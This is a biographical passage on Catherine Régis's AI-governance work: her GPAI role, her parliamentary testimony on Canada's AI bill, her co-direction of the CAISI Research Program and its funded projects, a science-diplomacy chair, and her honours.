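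On December 3, 2026, IVADO published *Gouvernance de l'IA en entreprise*, a document on how company boards should govern AI. Among the large companies in Canada's TSX 60 stock index, the share that named AI as a significant risk rose from 75 per cent in 2025 to 93 per cent in 2026, and the share reporting direct oversight by the board rose from 58 to 87 per cent. Few say how they manage the risk. The document recommends that directors learn more about AI, that companies modernise their risk management, and that policymakers give companies clearer direction. Régis took part in the discussion behind the document and sits on the committee that approved it, but IVADO wrote the text, so it reflects her views less directly than the code does.

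She has also tried to reach people who don't read policy briefs. With Jean-Luc Parouty, a research engineer at a Grenoble AI institute, she organised "Juger l'IA" ("Judging AI"), a mock trial announced for November 11, 2026 at Université de Montréal. Researchers and students were to play the judge, lawyers and witnesses, a real chatbot would take part live, and the audience would deliver the verdict. Régis, who trained as a mediator, says in *Colloque en lumière* (Augereau, 2026) that the aim is to equip the public rather than to persuade it, and that a trial is useful because people have to hear both sides.

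### Two edited books

Régis has co-edited two general books on AI. *Missing Links in AI Governance*, published by UNESCO in 2023, is about gaps in how the world governs AI. *Human-Centered AI*, published by Routledge and CRC Press in 2024, draws on several disciplines to discuss AI for policymakers, auditors and users.

She edited the second book with Maria Luciana Axente, Atsuo Kishimoto and Jean-Louis Denis, her frequent collaborator on health policy. Taylor & Francis, which owns both imprints that published the book, ranked it among its ten must-read books on AI.

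## Public appointments and honours

Most of Régis's public appointments have been to advisory bodies, which could study problems and publish recommendations but couldn't make governments or companies follow them. Since December 2024, she has also helped decide how to spend public money as co-director of the research program at the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI).

### The Global Partnership on AI

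The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a Canadian and French project. It brought together academics and people from governments, industry, civil society and international organisations to work on AI research and its practical uses. Experts from 25 countries were taking part by early 2022, and the partnership later grew to 29 member states.

Régis belonged to its working group on responsible AI from the start. She became co-chair in January 2022 alongside Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of robotics, AI and ethics at Sorbonne University. In an interview with Mila, she said her job was to suggest new projects, lead plenary meetings, oversee the make-up of the sub-groups and publicise their progress.

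She later told Parliament that she held the post from January 2, 2022, to December 2023. Mila's French biography of her lists 2021 to 2023 instead, and an earlier CIFAR biography lists 2022 to 2024. Her own dates are the most precise and fit a two-year term.

Mila's *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022) describes three of the working group's projects. Yoshua Bengio led one on speeding up the discovery of drugs in the public domain. Another dealt with using AI against climate change, and the third with helping governments and social networks regulate harmful content. All three were under way when Régis became co-chair, and the climate team had already delivered its 50 recommendations, so she oversaw the projects but can take little credit for starting them.

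She says the post led her into international work. In 2022 the United Nations Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) also selected her as a fellow in its program on science diplomacy, a subject in which she later took up a chair.

### Testimony on Canada's AI bill

Soon after leaving the GPAI post, Régis appeared before the House of Commons industry committee to discuss the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, which the government had introduced in 2022. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and created a commissioner to oversee them. Her opening statement, from the committee's 108th meeting, is on openparliament.ca. In it, she mentions that the European Union had moved closer to adopting its own AI rules the week before, which places the meeting in early 2024.

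Régis supported the bill and thought it urgent. She told the committee that she had wanted binding AI law for five years, and that people consulted for the Montreal Declaration had identified a suitable legal framework as the first need. She also argued that Canada needed clear national standards to have a credible voice in international negotiations. That argument is plausible but easy to overstate, because Canada had helped found GPAI without such a law.

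She asked for two main changes. The first was to make the commissioner more independent of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department responsible for industry. The government funds AI companies and research, so a commissioner close to the department might hesitate to act against something it had paid for. Régis wanted to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest, the same standard she had applied to medical associations in 2008. Her options included:

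- a separate office with enough money and qualified staff
- the power to impose financial penalties or order a company to correct a problem
- a role in recommending new regulations, mainly through a public annual report
- a way for members of the public to report problems directly to the commissioner

In 2014 she had argued against giving Quebec's health ombudsman binding powers. She does not address the difference in her opening statement. A reasonable explanation is that a public hospital answers to a government that can step in when it ignores a recommendation, while a private AI company does not, so moral authority would probably achieve less with the company.

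Régis's other recommendation, which she called fundamental, was that the law require human rights impact assessments covering the individuals and groups a system might affect. She suggested that companies could publish part of these assessments. The bill took human rights into account in defining which systems counted as high-impact, but it was less clear that a company would have to consider them when assessing what its own system might do. Under her proposal, a company that sold software for screening job applicants, for example, would have to check whether the software put some groups at a disadvantage, and do so before anyone complained.

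The proposal's weakness is that the company would judge its own product and would have an interest in finding little wrong. Partial publication would help only if the published part included the unfavourable findings. An independent commissioner could check the unpublished part, so her second recommendation depends heavily on her first.

Neither became law, because the bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. The following month Canada signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but signing it didn't create a commissioner or give Canadians a new way to complain. In June 2026 the government published ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Its chapter on protecting Canadians includes plans for new privacy and online safety laws and a program to certify trustworthy AI products, but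 not a general law on high-impact systems.

### The CAISI Research Program

The federal government launched CAISI in November 2024, joining an international network of national AI safety institutes, and gave CIFAR $27 million to run an independent research program within the institute. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that CAISI has no regulatory authority. Its role is to fund research and inform policy. If researchers on a funded project find a dangerous flaw in a commercial system, they can publish it and warn the government, but CAISI can't order the developer to fix it.

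CIFAR announced Régis and Nicolas Papernot as co-directors of the CAISI Research Program on December 12, 2024. They lead its scientific work and chair a research council that meets monthly to set priorities and decide what to fund. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists nine other members. Most of the academics among them are computer scientists, though Geoffrey Rockwell of the University of Alberta works on philosophy and the ethics of technology.

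CIFAR gives the two directors the same duties, so their division of work comes mostly from their expertise. Papernot is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, where he also has a post in the law faculty. He studies the security and privacy of machine learning, including how systems perform when someone tries to make them fail, and how to remove a person's data from a system that has already learned from it. Régis works on human rights and regulation. At a webinar in February 2025, Papernot explained most of the material on training data, privacy technology and testing, while Régis spoke more about building a research community, reaching policymakers and keeping in touch with industry.

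*Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (Brooks, 2024) includes a joint interview with Papernot in which Régis explained a lawyer's role in AI safety. She said that legal scholars instinctively "anticipate risks and find ways to minimize them." She also wants ways to monitor AI systems throughout their lives and provide remedies, so that institutions can respond when something goes wrong.

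The part about remedies is the better answer. Engineers and doctors anticipate risks too, but deciding who is responsible for a harm and what the injured person should receive is a legal question. Régis has worked on that question since her time at the patients' group. The program can pay people to study remedies but can't provide them.

#### What the program has funded

The program mainly funds Catalyst Projects, which usually receive $100,000 for up to a year, and Solution Networks, which work on longer-term problems and receive up to $700,000 over two or three years. CIFAR at first expected to fund up to six Catalyst Projects (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks*), but it funded ten in the first round. In 2026 it added a group of projects on alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

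| Announced | Projects | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst Projects | $100,000 each |
| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | $700,000 each |
| February 2026 | 4 alignment projects | $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second |
| March 2026 | 8 Catalyst Projects | over $1 million in total |

These 24 projects account for just over $4 million of the $27 million. The program also invited proposals for up to three more Solution Networks, due April 21, 2026, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026).

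The first ten projects were fairly technical. Bengio leads one on the hidden reasons behind large language models' decisions, and others deal with AI-assisted coding, autonomous chemistry laboratories and models that memorise private information. The two Solution Networks are closer to law and social policy. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* reports that one deals with AI systems that treat speakers of some dialects unfairly, and the other aims to protect courts from AI-generated content.

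The alignment projects belong to an international coalition led by Britain's AI Security Institute. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes one by Bei Jiang, a University of Alberta researcher who proposes to adapt statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often a language model produces extremely rare failures. Ordinary testing may never find a failure that happens once in ten million uses, but a popular chatbot could still produce it regularly.

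All eight projects in the March 2026 round draw on the social sciences and humanities. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes several that touch on subjects Régis has written about. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik will survey a representative sample of voters several times to find out whether talking repeatedly with the same chatbot changes their political views more than a single conversation does. Michael Inzlicht is studying whether a chatbot's apparent empathy makes people trust it too much and so make worse medical decisions. Another team is working out how to certify AI for particular professional roles, which is close to Régis's work with Quebec's professional orders. A council of eleven people makes the funding decisions, so the overlap is only suggestive and doesn't show which projects she favoured.

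The program's scope has widened. In February 2025 the co-directors said they would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy breaches and discrimination, rather than the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. They also ruled out research on AI's environmental effects, to make the best use of a limited budget. By January 2026 CIFAR's list of the program's concerns included the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026). The alignment grants followed a month later.

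#### Safety and the push for adoption

While the program was getting started, governments were shifting their focus from AI safety to adoption. In June 2025 Régis told The Canadian Press that this worried her, but that Canada could use its research strength as a form of soft power (iNFOnews, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). She usually argues that the two aims are compatible. "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," she said at the February 2025 webinar.

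Taken literally, this claim is too strong. In its 2026 strategy, the federal government reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, yet 37 per cent of individuals use it. People often use technology they distrust, especially when an employer expects it or everyone around them does. Her further claim that unforeseen safety problems will set adoption back is more defensible. The government makes much the same argument in the strategy, where it treats trust as a condition of wider use.

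It has also promised CAISI another $50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and evaluate AI models openly. McLauchlan (2026) confirms the figure in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The money is for the institute as a whole, so we can't tell how much will reach the program Régis co-directs.

Even with this money, public research will remain small beside the industry it studies. Lowey compares the program's $27 million with Amazon's capital spending, which the company expected to average about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025. Régis said that she saw no easy solution and that the gap would keep growing unless governments paid for independent research. Some safety work costs far less than building a model, but researchers still need computing power and access to the systems they are testing. A research program with no regulatory power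 can't make companies provide that access.

The program's funding is also in slight tension with her testimony, because it comes from ISED, the department from which she wanted the AI commissioner to be more independent. The conflict is milder here, since CIFAR runs the program separately and nobody expects it to police companies. Still, ISED wants more Canadians to use AI while also paying for much of the public research into whether AI is safe.

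### Science diplomacy and other international roles

By 2026 Régis also held a chair on science diplomacy and the global governance of AI at Université de Montréal. The Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the province's research funding agency, created the chair through a competition run with the office of Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion.

Science diplomacy works in two directions, as Université Laval (2024) explained when it announced plans for a chair in the subject with Sorbonne Université. Scientists can give diplomats the knowledge they need to cooperate on problems such as climate change or generative AI, and diplomats can help scientists work together across borders.

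Régis's chair applies both ideas to AI. She will study whether science diplomacy is a useful approach to governing AI, and how AI could help people who practise science diplomacy. In *Quebec launches network of research chairs in science diplomacy*, Quirion says the chair will produce policy briefs, training programs and a regularly updated map of AI governance initiatives around the world. The map could help a small foreign ministry, which may not have the staff to follow every new declaration, standard and committee.

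Her co-researchers come from ten institutions, of which only HEC Montréal is in Canada. The European partners are Oxford, Bologna, Geneva, Umeå and Jesus College, Cambridge, where Régis is also a senior research associate. The others are the Universidad de los Andes and three African universities: Yaoundé II, Abomey-Calavi and the Université numérique Cheikh Hamidou Kane. Régis has said she wants to reduce the "AI divide" between countries, and the African partners may help her team avoid studying it only from the perspective of richer countries.

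The FRQ requires its science diplomacy chairs to attract international funding and to pursue research that would be impossible without partners abroad. The original plan, according to Scientifique en chef du Québec (2026), was for seven chairs, but the network has eight. Régis's is the only one devoted to AI. The others cover:

- the Arctic and outer space
- fish stocks
- food security in Africa
- climate
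- early childhood education
- Indigenous knowledge
- science diplomacy more generally, at Université Laval with Sorbonne Université

Quirion calls the network ambitious and exciting, though his office helped to create it. It is too early to judge the chair's results. Its central idea seems most promising where governments disagree because they lack reliable information about what AI can do. It may help much less where they understand the technology well enough but want different things, as when a rule that one country favours would hurt another country's companies.

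In 2025 Mila published Régis's policy paper on the development of the UN Scientific Panel on AI, an attempt to give governments shared scientific advice.

Her other international roles have been smaller. According to IVADO's profile, she joined the technical committee for UNESCO's program on AI and the rule of law in 2024. The profile also lists her as a 2025 member of the G7 Gender Equality Advisory Council, under the Canadian government, and of an AI advisory group on elections linked to the International Foundation for Electoral Systems and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

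### Honours

Régis's main honour came in 2026, when her own city, Montréal, made her an Officer of the Ordre de Montréal, the rank between knight and commander. The Ordre is the city's highest honour, according to Ville de Montréal's *The city presents insignia to the 2024 recipients* (2024). Chamber of Commerce of Metropolitan Montreal's *The 132 Great Montrealers honoured as commanders of the Ordre de Montréal* explains that the city created it in 2016 as a legacy of its 375th anniversary and admits 17 people a year after a public call for nominations. CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin Named Knight of the Order of Montreal* (2026), about another of that year's recipients, dates the ceremony to May 8.

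In its citation, the city recognises Régis for her work on AI and the responsible governance of digital technology. It mentions her part in the Montreal Declaration, her work with Mila, her efforts to inform the public and her interventions at the OECD, the G7 and the World Health Organization, and credits her with helping to build Montréal's reputation for thinking about AI governance and the preservation of democracy. It does not mention health law, the field in which she spent most of her career. The Ordre rewards contributions to the city, so it is good evidence of her public standing in Montréal but not a scholarly judgement of her research.

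Her biographies overstate the number of her honours. Under "Awards", CIFAR lists her Canada Research Chair and two items from Taylor & Francis: its must-read ranking of *Human-Centered AI* and its "Inspiring Women in AI" feature. The publisher was promoting its own book and one of the book's editors, so neither item is comparable to a prize from an independent jury. In the earlier French version, CIFAR also listed the GPAI post and the UNITAR fellowship as prizes.

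The Canada Research Chair and the FRQ chair are posts rather than prizes, but funders award them selectively. They are probably better evidence of how other researchers regard her work than either of the publisher's lists is.
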